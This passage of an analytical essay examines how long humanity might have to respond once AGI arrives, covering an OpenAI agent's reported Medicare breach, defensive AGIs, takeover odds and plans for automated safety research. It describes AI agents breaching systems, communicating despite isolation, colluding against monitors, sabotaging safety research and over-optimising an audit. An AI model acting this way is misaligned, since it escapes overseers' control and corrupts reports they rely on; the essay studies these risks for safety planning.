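People can prepare for the next incident after a warning shot, and OpenAI seems to have done so. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden internet use. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, and promised to notify victims before it fully understands what happened. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government services and found none.

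Cutting the delay from 83 days to two is a big improvement, but it is a single case, reported by OpenAI itself, and it involved the kind of misbehaviour the company had just learned to look for. The simple model of rivalry predicts failed attacks, which would give people more practice, but a patient AGI could learn from them too.

Governments have also started to write rules. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, though OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome a law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that on 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Australia also accepted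 all 18 recommendations of a government review.

The review's wording is less firm than the announcement. It recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and its findings remain unpublished. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that it is also unclear how long companies would have to report an incident. Even a two-day deadline would be slow compared with attackers, who now exploit a newly found vulnerability within about ten hours, down from two and a half years, according to Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke.

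A deadline also doesn't shorten the time before a company knows it has something to report. Requiring OpenAI to notify the victim within 48 hours of recording the Medicare breach on 12 August would have cut 27 days from the 83, but the 54 days before 12 August would still have passed.

The final report of an Australian parliamentary committee, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), recommends putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same kind of access as employees. This might shorten those 54 days by speeding up detection, but OpenAI's employees already had that access when they saw the signs in May and June. Evaluators would also have to recognise what they were seeing and get somebody to act on it.

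The committee also proposes stopping regulators from using certain mandatory reports to penalise the companies that submit them. Without this protection, a company might have a reason to search less thoroughly for breaches. These proposals are not yet law, and the government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027.

Cotra is not sure there will be another warning as clear as the Hugging Face attack before it is too late, because later systems could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find. Experience can speed up the steps that follow detection. In the three-year example, cutting those steps from ten weeks to one would leave people twelve weeks to respond instead of three. But if the AGI stayed hidden for three months longer, they would have no time to respond.

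## Whether other AGIs would protect people

People are slow to notice problems and decide how to respond, and an aligned AGI could do much of this for them. It could read every log as it came in, tell a company within minutes which of its systems had gone wrong, and respond as fast as the AGI it was fighting. But people who build an AGI for this purpose may end up with another misaligned one, with access to everything they wanted it to protect.

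### What a defensive AGI could do

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described several defensive uses of AI in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). He imagined a leading company, Magma, that expects within a year to build AI capable of transforming the world. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. If its systems turn out to be safe, Magma spreads them through the economy to make it harder for misaligned systems of similar ability to cause trouble.

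Safe systems could find and repair the software weaknesses that a misaligned AGI would use to escape, copy itself or sabotage rivals. An AGI might find these weaknesses in hours, but repairs only help once someone installs them. That can be slow in power stations and hospitals, which often run old equipment that their staff can't easily update or switch off.

Magma could also give companies and governments tools to detect dangerous actions by misaligned AI or by people using AI. An aligned AGI could continuously run the kind of review that eventually uncovered the Medicare breach.

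Karnofsky expects competition to slow a rogue AGI's growth. A misaligned AGI can easily make money and gain influence if nobody else can do what it does. If aligned AGIs already offer the same services, it earns less and may decide that a takeover isn't worth trying. Careless companies would also have less to gain from deploying a risky system. Governments could use aligned AGIs to keep up with a rogue's weapons, though Karnofsky admits that military uses have their own dangers.

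Defence against engineered diseases depends more on the physical world. An AGI could spot an unusual outbreak early and design a vaccine quickly, but design is already fast. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Masks and air filters would help sooner if people had stockpiled them.

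An aligned AGI that arrives a few weeks before the point of no return could repair some software and search for rogue copies. It would probably need months to protect people against a new disease, and perhaps years to build an industrial base that could match a rogue AGI's.

This works only if the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the dangerous ones. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky has Magma keep improving its systems so that they stay ahead of everyone else's. If the first AGI is misaligned, the defenders start behind. They could make up for this with more chips, but people would have to know which AGI to give them to, and a misaligned AGI would also offer to act as a defender.

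### How many aligned AGIs it would take

Suppose each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and that one AGI's result has no effect on another's. The chance that at least one of *n* AGIs is aligned is then

1 − 0.9^*n*

If each AGI independently has a 10% chance of protecting people, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five AGIs and 65% with ten. But if all of them use the same training method, and it either works for all or fails for all, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many AGIs people build.

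Whether one AGI is aligned is probably partly correlated with whether the others are. If there is an even chance that ten AGIs succeed or fail together and an even chance that their results are independent, the chance of at least one aligned AGI is 38%. Shared failure seems a serious possibility because developers use similar methods and data and have the same difficulty judging the results. Karnofsky warns that punishing bad behaviour may teach an AI to hide it until people can no longer stop it. Every company that relies on such punishment could end up with an unsafe AGI that looks safe.

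Later developers might instead learn from earlier failures. If each failure raised the next AGI's chance of being aligned by five percentage points, the chance that at least one of four AGIs would be aligned would be 54%, compared with 34% without any learning. Developers would have to discover each failure before training the next system, which is much more likely in three years than in six months.

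However, one aligned AGI among ten might not win. If ten equally strong AGIs fight until one controls everything, each is equally likely to win, so the chance that the winner is aligned is still 10%. Building more AGIs makes it more likely that an aligned one exists, but makes each one less likely to win.

More AGIs therefore help only if aligned ones can protect people without defeating everyone else. The number of aligned AGIs needed would depend on whether attack or defence is easier. The table assumes that there are ten AGIs with equal resources and that all the misaligned ones attack together.

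| Aligned AGIs needed | Attackers that each defender must hold off | Chance of having enough, if independent | Chance if all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 7% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 10% |

In both of the last two columns, an average of one AGI in ten is aligned. Independent attempts will probably produce one or two defenders, while a shared method usually produces none and occasionally produces ten. If protecting people takes three or more defenders, a shared method is more likely to produce enough.

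### Whether attack is easier than defence

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a "many-to-one" problem that has often favoured attackers, who need to find only one weak point while defenders have to protect many.

Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each find some of them at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If each finds one, there is a 99% chance that the flaws are different and the attacker gets in. Even if each finds 99, there is still a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one the defender missed. The attacker is certain to fail only if the defender finds all 100. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, makes a similar point, drawing on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Attackers may have the advantage while both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it once they can find nearly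 every flaw. AGIs might make that practical for software, but probably not in the first few weeks.

A takeover, however, requires more than one break-in. A rogue AGI might have to steal computing power, earn money, recruit helpers, sabotage rivals and acquire weapons without anyone stopping it. If it has an 80% chance of getting away with each step, its chance of completing all five is 33%, and its chance of completing ten is 11%. Defenders need to catch it only once, provided they can still stop it at that point.

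Optimists also point out that law-abiding people have kept criminals more or less under control for thousands of years. That is encouraging, but criminals are usually a minority with fewer resources than the state, and they can't copy themselves. The comparison would be much closer if most AGIs were aligned.

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that attack may be easier than defence even if people have aligned AGIs. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* explains that he was mainly concerned with an all-out attack before people have strengthened their networks and institutions, in particular one that sets off a nuclear war. In a passage quoted by the commenter Max Ra, Byrnes lists some advantages an out-of-control AGI would have. It can steal, lie, spread disinformation and cause pandemics or blackouts, and it doesn't need to get people with different priorities to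 agree.

Law and caution also slow defenders down. A company can't legally break into thousands of strangers' computers to delete a rogue AGI's copies, and a cautious government would hesitate to let its own AGI do so. If the company asks permission, it warns the rogue. The rogue needs nobody's permission, so the time spent agreeing on and authorising a response delays only the defenders. Governments could reduce these delays by deciding in advance what a defensive AGI may do, but they would then have to trust it with those powers before an emergency.

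Defenders also have advantages, since they can work openly, buy chips legally and call the police, while a rogue AGI must spend much of its effort hiding. These advantages are most useful against an AGI that wants to rule the world, because it needs an economy and has to keep control of it. They help less against one that only wants to destroy. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for attacks where a single success could be enough, such as a pathogen or a nuclear exchange, and where excellent software defences would not make up for a failure.

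### Is a world with many AGIs safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that each AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. They prefer a world with a large population of superintelligences to a world run by just one, which would have only that 10% chance. About a tenth of a large population would almost certainly be aligned, so humanity would have at least some powerful advocates. Humans might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

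The comparison depends on each AGI's alignment being independent of the others'. If they are either all aligned or all misaligned, there is a 10% chance that every AGI is aligned and a 90% chance that none would advocate for humans. Humanity's odds are then no better than with one superintelligence, and the AGIs might also fight each other.

Even if each AGI's alignment is independent of the others', an aligned tenth may be too small a minority to protect people. Small states survive partly because larger ones want them as allies or would lose too much by conquering them. Humans and the aligned AGIs would need something similar to offer or threaten. They might not ask for much, though, and could perhaps trade most of space for Earth's safety, as the American AI does in the AI Futures Project's story. The argument is therefore a stronger case that people might survive than that they might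 stay in charge.

War is the main objection that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein raise themselves. Humans could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict, even if many of the AGIs were aligned. Let *s* be the chance that there are enough aligned AGIs to protect people if no such war happens, and *w* the chance that a war destroys humanity anyway. Many AGIs are safer than one if

(1 − *w*) × *s* > 10%

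If one aligned AGI in ten is enough, *s* is 65% and many AGIs are safer than one unless *w* is above about 85%. If it takes two, the limit on *w* is 62%. If all AGIs share the same failures, *s* is 10%, and any risk of war makes many AGIs worse than one.

It is also unclear whether many AGIs would survive long enough to restrain each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the first AGI preparing an attack while the second prepares a defence. The first wins if

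Attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how much later the second AGI starts. The length of takeoff doesn't matter, because the model assumes it is the same for both AGIs. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes three, the second AGI is ready 12 days before the attack is complete. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes six, the second AGI starts too late to defend itself. With the four-month lag used in the earlier examples, the second AGI has a chance only if an attack takes more than four months.

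Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that attacks will take less time than both defences and the lag. This would make a single winner more likely, which they consider less safe. The outlook in their model improves if there are several AGIs that don't know which of them is ahead. An attacker then has to defeat all the others, and each AGI has more reason to spend its time on defence. Such a balance is much easier to reach if the first attack takes years to prepare than if it takes days.

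### Why more AGIs might only add danger

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption of a 10% chance of alignment. They hold that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that one built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If the chance of alignment is one in a thousand, ten independent attempts give only about a 1% chance that at least one succeeds. Each new project also adds a system that could escape and a team that could make a fatal mistake, so on this view a longer window is dangerous if people use it to build more AGIs.

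The danger is greater if people build the new AGIs as guards. A system that repairs software across the internet needs access to much of the internet, and one that protects against engineered diseases needs information about how someone might make them. If each guard has a 10% chance of being aligned and nobody can tell which ones are, people will give this access or information to a misaligned system nine times out of ten.

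Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is less persuasive if the guards don't need to be very capable. It is mainly about superintelligence, and a system that only searches code for errors might be useful without being nearly that capable. Karnofsky calls the risk of misaligned AI "serious but not inevitable". He suggests using systems with limited abilities, such as ones that don't plan many steps ahead, and having different AIs check each other's reasoning. But a superintelligent attacker may be too clever for limited guards, so they are most likely to help early in the window, while the first AGI is still close to human ability.

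Mutual checking might work even with misaligned AGIs, if each gained by exposing the others. If each of ten monitors had an independent 30% chance of reporting a plot, the chance of at least one report would be 97%. But if the monitors were copies that all made the same choice, it would be only 30%. People would also have to believe the report, and a plotting AGI could make false reports about its rivals.

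AGIs might also collude instead of exposing each other, and they would not have to be superintelligent to be a threat. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. Developers could make collusion harder by training monitors in different ways and limiting contact between them, though OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found ways to communicate.

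### When the first AGI is safe

The first AGI might instead be aligned and belong to a careful developer. The developer's lead is then the time it has to prepare before a less careful project catches up. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky says that the careful developer may cause the catastrophe itself if it moves too fast, but that someone less cautious may cause it if the developer moves too slowly.

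The developer can't be sure that its AGI is safe, either. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a response to Karnofsky, gives the example of two companies, the first with a 10% chance of building an aligned AGI and the second with a 4% chance. After testing its system, the first company may well find that its chance has fallen below 4%, in which case it should prefer to let the second company go ahead.

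Suppose a test has a 60% chance of lowering the first company's estimate that its AGI is aligned to 2%, and a 40% chance of raising it to 22%. If the company deploys regardless of the result, the deployed AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If it lets its rival deploy instead after a bad result, that chance rises to 11.2%. The gain is small, and the company would need enough of a lead to run the test and would have to care more about the outcome than about winning.

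In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky says too many developers genuinely want to race, and he rejects the idea that every company secretly wishes it could slow down. That makes agreements like this harder, and a careful developer should probably expect the others to keep racing.

A longer window then gives defenders more time, but it gives careless builders more time too. Suppose six new AGIs appear each year, one in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous one has an even chance of causing a catastrophe. If defences don't improve, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.3 a year. If *m* is the expected number over the whole period, the chance of at least one is

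1 − e^(−*m*)

The table compares this with a world in which aligned AGIs strengthen defences enough to halve a dangerous AGI's chance of success every year.

| Time after the first careless project arrives | Chance of catastrophe if defences don't improve | Chance if defences improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 19% |
| 3 years | 59% | 32% |
| 10 years | 95% | 35% |

If defences stay the same, a catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run. If they improve, more than half of the risk comes in the first year, when they are weakest. A careful developer with a one-year lead could complete the first halving before any careless project arrived, which would reduce the ten-year risk from 35% to 19%.

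That benefit disappears if careless builders multiply as fast as defences improve. Their number could grow if chips become cheaper, researchers publish better methods or thieves copy existing models. If the number of new AGIs doubles every year, that cancels the yearly halving, and the chance of catastrophe over ten years returns to 95%.

AGIs that are aligned only in the sense that they follow their owners' orders may also become dangerous as they spread. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that somebody will eventually order one to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI could build self-replicating factories underground, or even in space, and develop weapons there until it was ready. The first owner to try this would probably win, so every owner is under pressure to go first. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, similarly thinks that the basic danger is the power superintelligence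 confers, whether or not anyone controls it.

The post on solving alignment suggests that humanity could survive a handful of AGI owners for a while, much as it has survived nine nuclear powers. The main hope it describes is that the first owners will agree to a global moratorium on new AGIs and use their own AGIs to enforce it. People who share that hope would want to use a long window to keep the number of AGIs small.

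## What safety work fits into weeks, months or years

A long window would also give people time for safety research, and AI systems could do some of it. Once these systems can do most AI research, a company could have them work on making the next generation of AI safe. That generation would help with the one after it, and so on. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include something like this in their published safety plans.

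Cotra calls the period in which the plan could work *crunch time*, when AI is speeding up AI research but is not yet uncontrollable. She defends using AI to solve the problem that AI creates, an idea that many people who worry about AI dismiss. She points out that cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. She admits that crunch time leaves far less room for error, since society might have only a year or two to get it right.

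### What the plan needs

The plan needs a period in which AI is already very useful for safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Cotra thinks people must be able to see this period coming, and that it must last at least six months or a year without an extraordinary effort to slow down. If an AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

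It also needs AI that is good at more than AI research. Cotra imagines systems that are brilliant at making future models learn from less data but useless for everything else. They could speed up a company's research for six months without helping with safety, then stumble on a design that quickly became superintelligent.

She hopes for better, because much of safety research looks like ordinary AI research. AI already greatly speeds up the work of safety researchers she knows who train and test models. It helps much less with her own work, which involves making grants and what she calls "weird thinking". A company could use AI that is good at AI research to improve AI's weaker skills, but doing so would use up part of the window.

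A misaligned AI might deliberately do other protective work badly, as well as alignment research. Cotra points out that an AI that wanted to one day threaten people with a bioweapon would have a reason to sabotage research on defences against disease.

However, she thinks the most likely reason the plan would fail is that companies won't really try it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors are close behind. That could still be more than the number of humans who worked on safety before, but it would be a thousandth of the company's research effort.

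Cotra expects that, by default, about twelve months will pass between the automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI. She considers this too short and would rather society took ten or twenty years.

### Why more researchers cannot replace time

A year might sound like plenty if thousands of AI researchers work day and night. But some parts of a safety programme take as long as they take. Let *T* be the time people would need without AI, *f* the share of that time that nothing can shorten, and *k* how many times faster AI makes the rest. The length of the programme is then

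*S* = *T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *k*)

Suppose a programme would take people five years, and 20% of that time (one year) can't be shortened. If AI makes the rest 20 times faster, the other four years shrink to about ten weeks, and the programme takes 1.2 years. With infinitely fast AI researchers, it would still take one year. The table gives the length of a five-year programme under other assumptions.

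| Share that can't be shortened | Rest goes 20 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 5% | 5.9 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| 20% | 14.4 months | 12.5 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 31.5 months | 30.3 months | 30 months |

If 20% of a five-year project can't be sped up, doing the rest 100 times faster instead of 20 times faster saves only two months. To finish in six months with a twentyfold speed-up, the share that can't be sped up has to be about 5% or less. Three weeks would be too short even if all the work could be done 20 times faster, because the project would still take three months.

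Nobody has measured the fixed share of safety research, the part that adding more AI researchers can't speed up, but it would include waiting for tests and training runs to finish. Some faults take a long time to appear. If a model misbehaves only after working on a task for a week, each test of a possible fix takes at least a week. Training a large model can take months.

Physical production is slow too. Cotra thinks people should start stockpiling masks and vaccines before crunch time, because AI may become good at creating the threats these supplies protect against before it becomes good at running factories.

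People also have to check the AI's work. If they check everything, research can go only as fast as they can check it, but checking less may give the AI the power to take over. Cotra sees finding a way around this as a crucial step in the plan.

Finally, people have to agree on what to do, both when they first notice the danger and repeatedly afterwards. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, a proposal could pass through as many as four layers of staff. She agreed that a funder might hesitate for a long time before spending billions of dollars on AI labour, since the first signs of crunch time could be a false alarm. By the time it decided, chips might have become very expensive, or the leading company might have stopped selling access to its best model.

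Researchers can reduce the fixed share by running slow steps in parallel. Suppose the fixed year is four training runs of three months each. If the runs are independent and the company has enough chips, it can do all four at once and save nine months. But if each run depends on what researchers learned from the last, extra chips don't help. AI might still save time by predicting which experiments will fail, so researchers can skip them.

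### What each amount of time permits

How much time safety researchers get also depends on who is willing to give it to them. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes several plans by how much political will they require. Some end in a *handoff*, when humans let AI systems run safety research and make strategic decisions.

| Plan | Who backs it | Time for safety work | What it permits |
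|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | A fast and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, if any | Some safety research with limited computing power, and preparation for a handoff that might be safe |
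| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to build the political will for a better plan |

(The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed international version of Plan A, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.)

The five-year programme would fit into Plan A even without help from AI. It would fit into most of Plan B's range with a twentyfold speed-up and a fixed share of 20%. Under Plan C, with the same speed-up, a company with nine months could finish only if the fixed share was about a tenth or less. A company with two months couldn't finish at any fixed share, so it would have to choose a smaller programme and accept more risk.

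Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one person's judgement, and time alone doesn't explain the difference between them, because governments willing to cooperate for ten years would probably also spend more on safety and supervise companies more closely. Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which makes sense if the political will for A and B is unlikely to appear.

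The times in the table are also not quite the same as the window. A company that is nine months ahead of its rivals can spend nine months on safety before they catch up, but only if its own AI doesn't escape or take over first.

### How a company might spend a short lead

In 2026 Greenblatt and a co-author wrote a rough roadmap for a company in the position of Plan C. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead, and that its leaders would accept large costs to reduce the risk of a takeover, such as slowing down for several months. The roadmap has four phases:

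1. **Preparation.** This phase lasts until AI makes research labour at the company roughly three times faster. Until then, AI is too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation.** AI systems might now plot against the company, but they can also do a lot of useful safety work. The company tries to prevent the first and get as much as it can of the second, while it keeps making its AI more capable.
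3. **Pause.** The company stops increasing its AI's general abilities once they are just sufficient for a handoff. It then spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and improving the particular skills that safety work requires.
4. **After the handoff.** AI systems do almost all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. They need some of the lead too, because they also have to proceed carefully.

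The company saves most of its lead for the third phase because a month of safety work should achieve more then. Its AI researchers are faster by that point, and they can study systems closer to the ones people are worried about. The post *Slowing AI* adds that people near the end will have a better idea of what the critical models look like and may take the danger more seriously. It also points out that a company that uses up its lead now won't have it later.

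Suppose a company has a six-month lead and keeps one month for the period after the handoff. If it pauses early, when AI only doubles the speed of safety research, it can do ten months' worth of work in the other five. If it waits until AI makes research ten times faster, it can do 50 months' worth. But if 20% of the work can't go any faster, those figures fall to about eight and 18, so waiting roughly doubles the amount of work done instead of increasing it fivefold. Since waiting doesn't help with the work that AI can't speed up, the company should start that work as early as it can.

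The roadmap allows exceptions. A company with a large lead can stop earlier and still have enough time at the end. If its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods, it loses little by slowing down early, because its rivals slow down too. A company that might lose control of a smarter AI also has a reason to stop early, but the roadmap suggests accepting some of that risk to leave more time for making the handoff safe. In most cases, a company shouldn't build smarter AI before the handoff just to use it for research, because people would still need time to understand the results.

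The handoff is risky because it depends on a long chain of successors. The first AI systems in charge must be aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects. If each generation has a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that ten in a row go right is about 60%. The systems also have to deal with competitors. They can give away their method of aligning AI and hope that everyone uses it if it is cheap, but careless companies will probably ignore an expensive one.

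Greenblatt and his co-author write that the most likely outcome of their plan is arguably a misaligned takeover, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan recommends. They think companies will probably keep improving their AI for too long and never deliberately decide to hand over, and that people will simply become too slow to follow what their AI systems are doing. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a playbook for a developer with limited resources, similarly describes itself as "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world".

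If a handoff looks too risky, the roadmap suggests alternatives. The company could stop improving its AI, let rivals overtake it and put everything into safety research that those rivals might use. Or people could try to copy human brains into software, so that human minds could work at the speed of AI. With powerful AI and enormous amounts of money, that might take three to five years, though the roadmap gives this estimate with very low confidence. A company with a lead of a few months would have almost no hope of doing it in that time.

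### Giving AI researchers a score to improve

All of this assumes that AI can do good safety research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an encouraging test of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to fix a known fault in a small open-weight model. The ten faults they tested included lying under pressure, agreeing with users who are wrong and obeying disguised harmful requests.

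The agents started with a survey of earlier research. Each one then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got a score. Each agent could also see what the others had tried. A search lasted up to 48 hours.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

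Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They kept another test hidden from the agents. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

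The study also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the humans had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. But the comparison doesn't have to be fair for the agents to be useful to a company in crunch time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

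Another experiment came closer to the plan for crunch time. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. Anthropic's released version, after full alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet was optimising for this audit, so the 65% probably overstates how good its solution is. The early version had also already received some training relevant to alignment.

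A search that takes two or three days would fit into even a three-week window, but it can only fix faults that somebody already knows how to test for. The agents relied heavily on existing research. For example, 98% of their methods for stopping the model from agreeing with mistaken users built on the same published approach. When they had only one test to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so for a new fault somebody would first have to design several good tests.

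The searches were also fast because each attempt was short. If five agents try 150 methods between them and each method takes half an hour to train, the training takes 15 hours. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take three months. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder faults to appear only when models work on a task for days. They worry that safety research will then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

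### Taking the score away

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, got much worse results from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models and a separate budget for chips. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to safety research. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data.

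The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other complained that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no signal could work.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had tried, but gave up on them after weak tests with small datasets. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring ideas but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for running AI models.

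The agents had another copy of the AI review their drafts, and it rejected them in all fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and weakening their claims, when they should probably have started again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions. But neither paper was close to acceptance, so a little bias probably didn't change the result. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

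Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the task, though the agents also had different tools. An agent can try 150 things and keep the best if the task provides a score, but otherwise it has to judge for itself whether an idea is worth another week.

A good AI reviewer might provide the missing score, and companies could perhaps train AI researchers to satisfy that reviewer. The AI reviewers in the second study raised many of the same objections as the humans, though they buried the most serious ones among minor complaints. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

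### Research that is hard to check

Safety researchers face a harder version of this problem, because even human experts may be unable to tell whether the work is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system even if the AI systems doing its safety research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

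One such task is judging how much researchers can learn about a more powerful AI from the available tests. They can't safely test whether a possible superintelligence would take over by giving it the chance, so they have to study something else, such as its answers to questions about honesty or the behaviour of weaker models.

Another is combining the evidence from different studies. Shared failures matter as much here as they do among AGIs trained by the same method. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all depend on a single assumption. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, and people may not know which ones.

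Human researchers make these mistakes too, but an AI's mistakes may be harder to catch, because training it to produce work that people approve of removes only the errors they notice. There would also be far more work to check. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues wrote 1,601 short papers. At an hour each, one person would need about 40 working weeks to read them, longer than some of the windows under discussion.

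Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for this kind of work. One is to train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. But people who can't check the harder task can't easily tell whether it has. The other is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can make reliably. Some of the smaller judgements may still be difficult, though, and combining them brings back the problem of shared assumptions.

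Researchers could test these methods on questions that experts can answer but other people can't. If non-experts reach the right answers with AI help, that would be some reason to trust the same methods when nobody is an expert. Until then, success at fixing known faults is weak evidence that AI can judge whether its successor is safe.

More time might help, since science usually corrects its mistakes eventually. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because a company that wrongly concludes its AI is safe may deploy it and cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error. By contrast, nobody was in danger while physicists corrected the widespread nineteenth-century belief that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 gave them good reason to doubt it, and Einstein published a theory that didn't need it in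 1905.

That objection is strongest for superintelligence. If a company wrongly trusts an AGI of roughly human ability, people may still be able to discover the mistake, switch the system off and do better with the next one. In a window of several years, they might do this several times. So for research that is hard to check, an extra year while AI is near human level is probably worth much more than an extra year after it becomes superintelligent.

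## What it takes to lengthen the window, and what it costs

People can try to gain time by delaying the first AGI, slowing the step from AGI to superintelligence, or making a takeover harder for an AGI that already exists.

Delaying the first AGI does not lengthen the window, because it moves the start as well as the end. It can still help if people use the extra time to do some of the safety work in advance. Suppose the window lasts twelve months, people take four months to notice the danger and decide what to do, and the safety programme takes twelve months. They then have eight months for twelve months of work. If they delay AGI by a year and use that year to finish five months of the programme on weaker systems, the remaining seven months of work fit into the eight available.

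But factories keep making chips during the delay. If the first AGI arrives when there is ten times as much computing power, it may become superintelligent much faster, so the window may be shorter than it would have been a year earlier.

Slowing the step from AGI to superintelligence lengthens the window if an AGI needs more than human-level ability to win. To slow it, whoever has an AGI must choose not to use it to build better ones as fast as possible, which would be hard for a company with competitors.

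### Making a takeover harder

Better defences can delay an AGI without slowing AI research. These include stockpiles of masks and air filters, and repairs to software. Companies that make DNA to order can also check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus. Power stations can keep manual controls that work without software, armies can keep AI systems away from their weapons, and robot makers can fit switches that only a person can reach.

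These measures don't make anyone lose a race. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists resilience among seven areas where governments could act now. It includes only policies that have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. The recommendations are also meant to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

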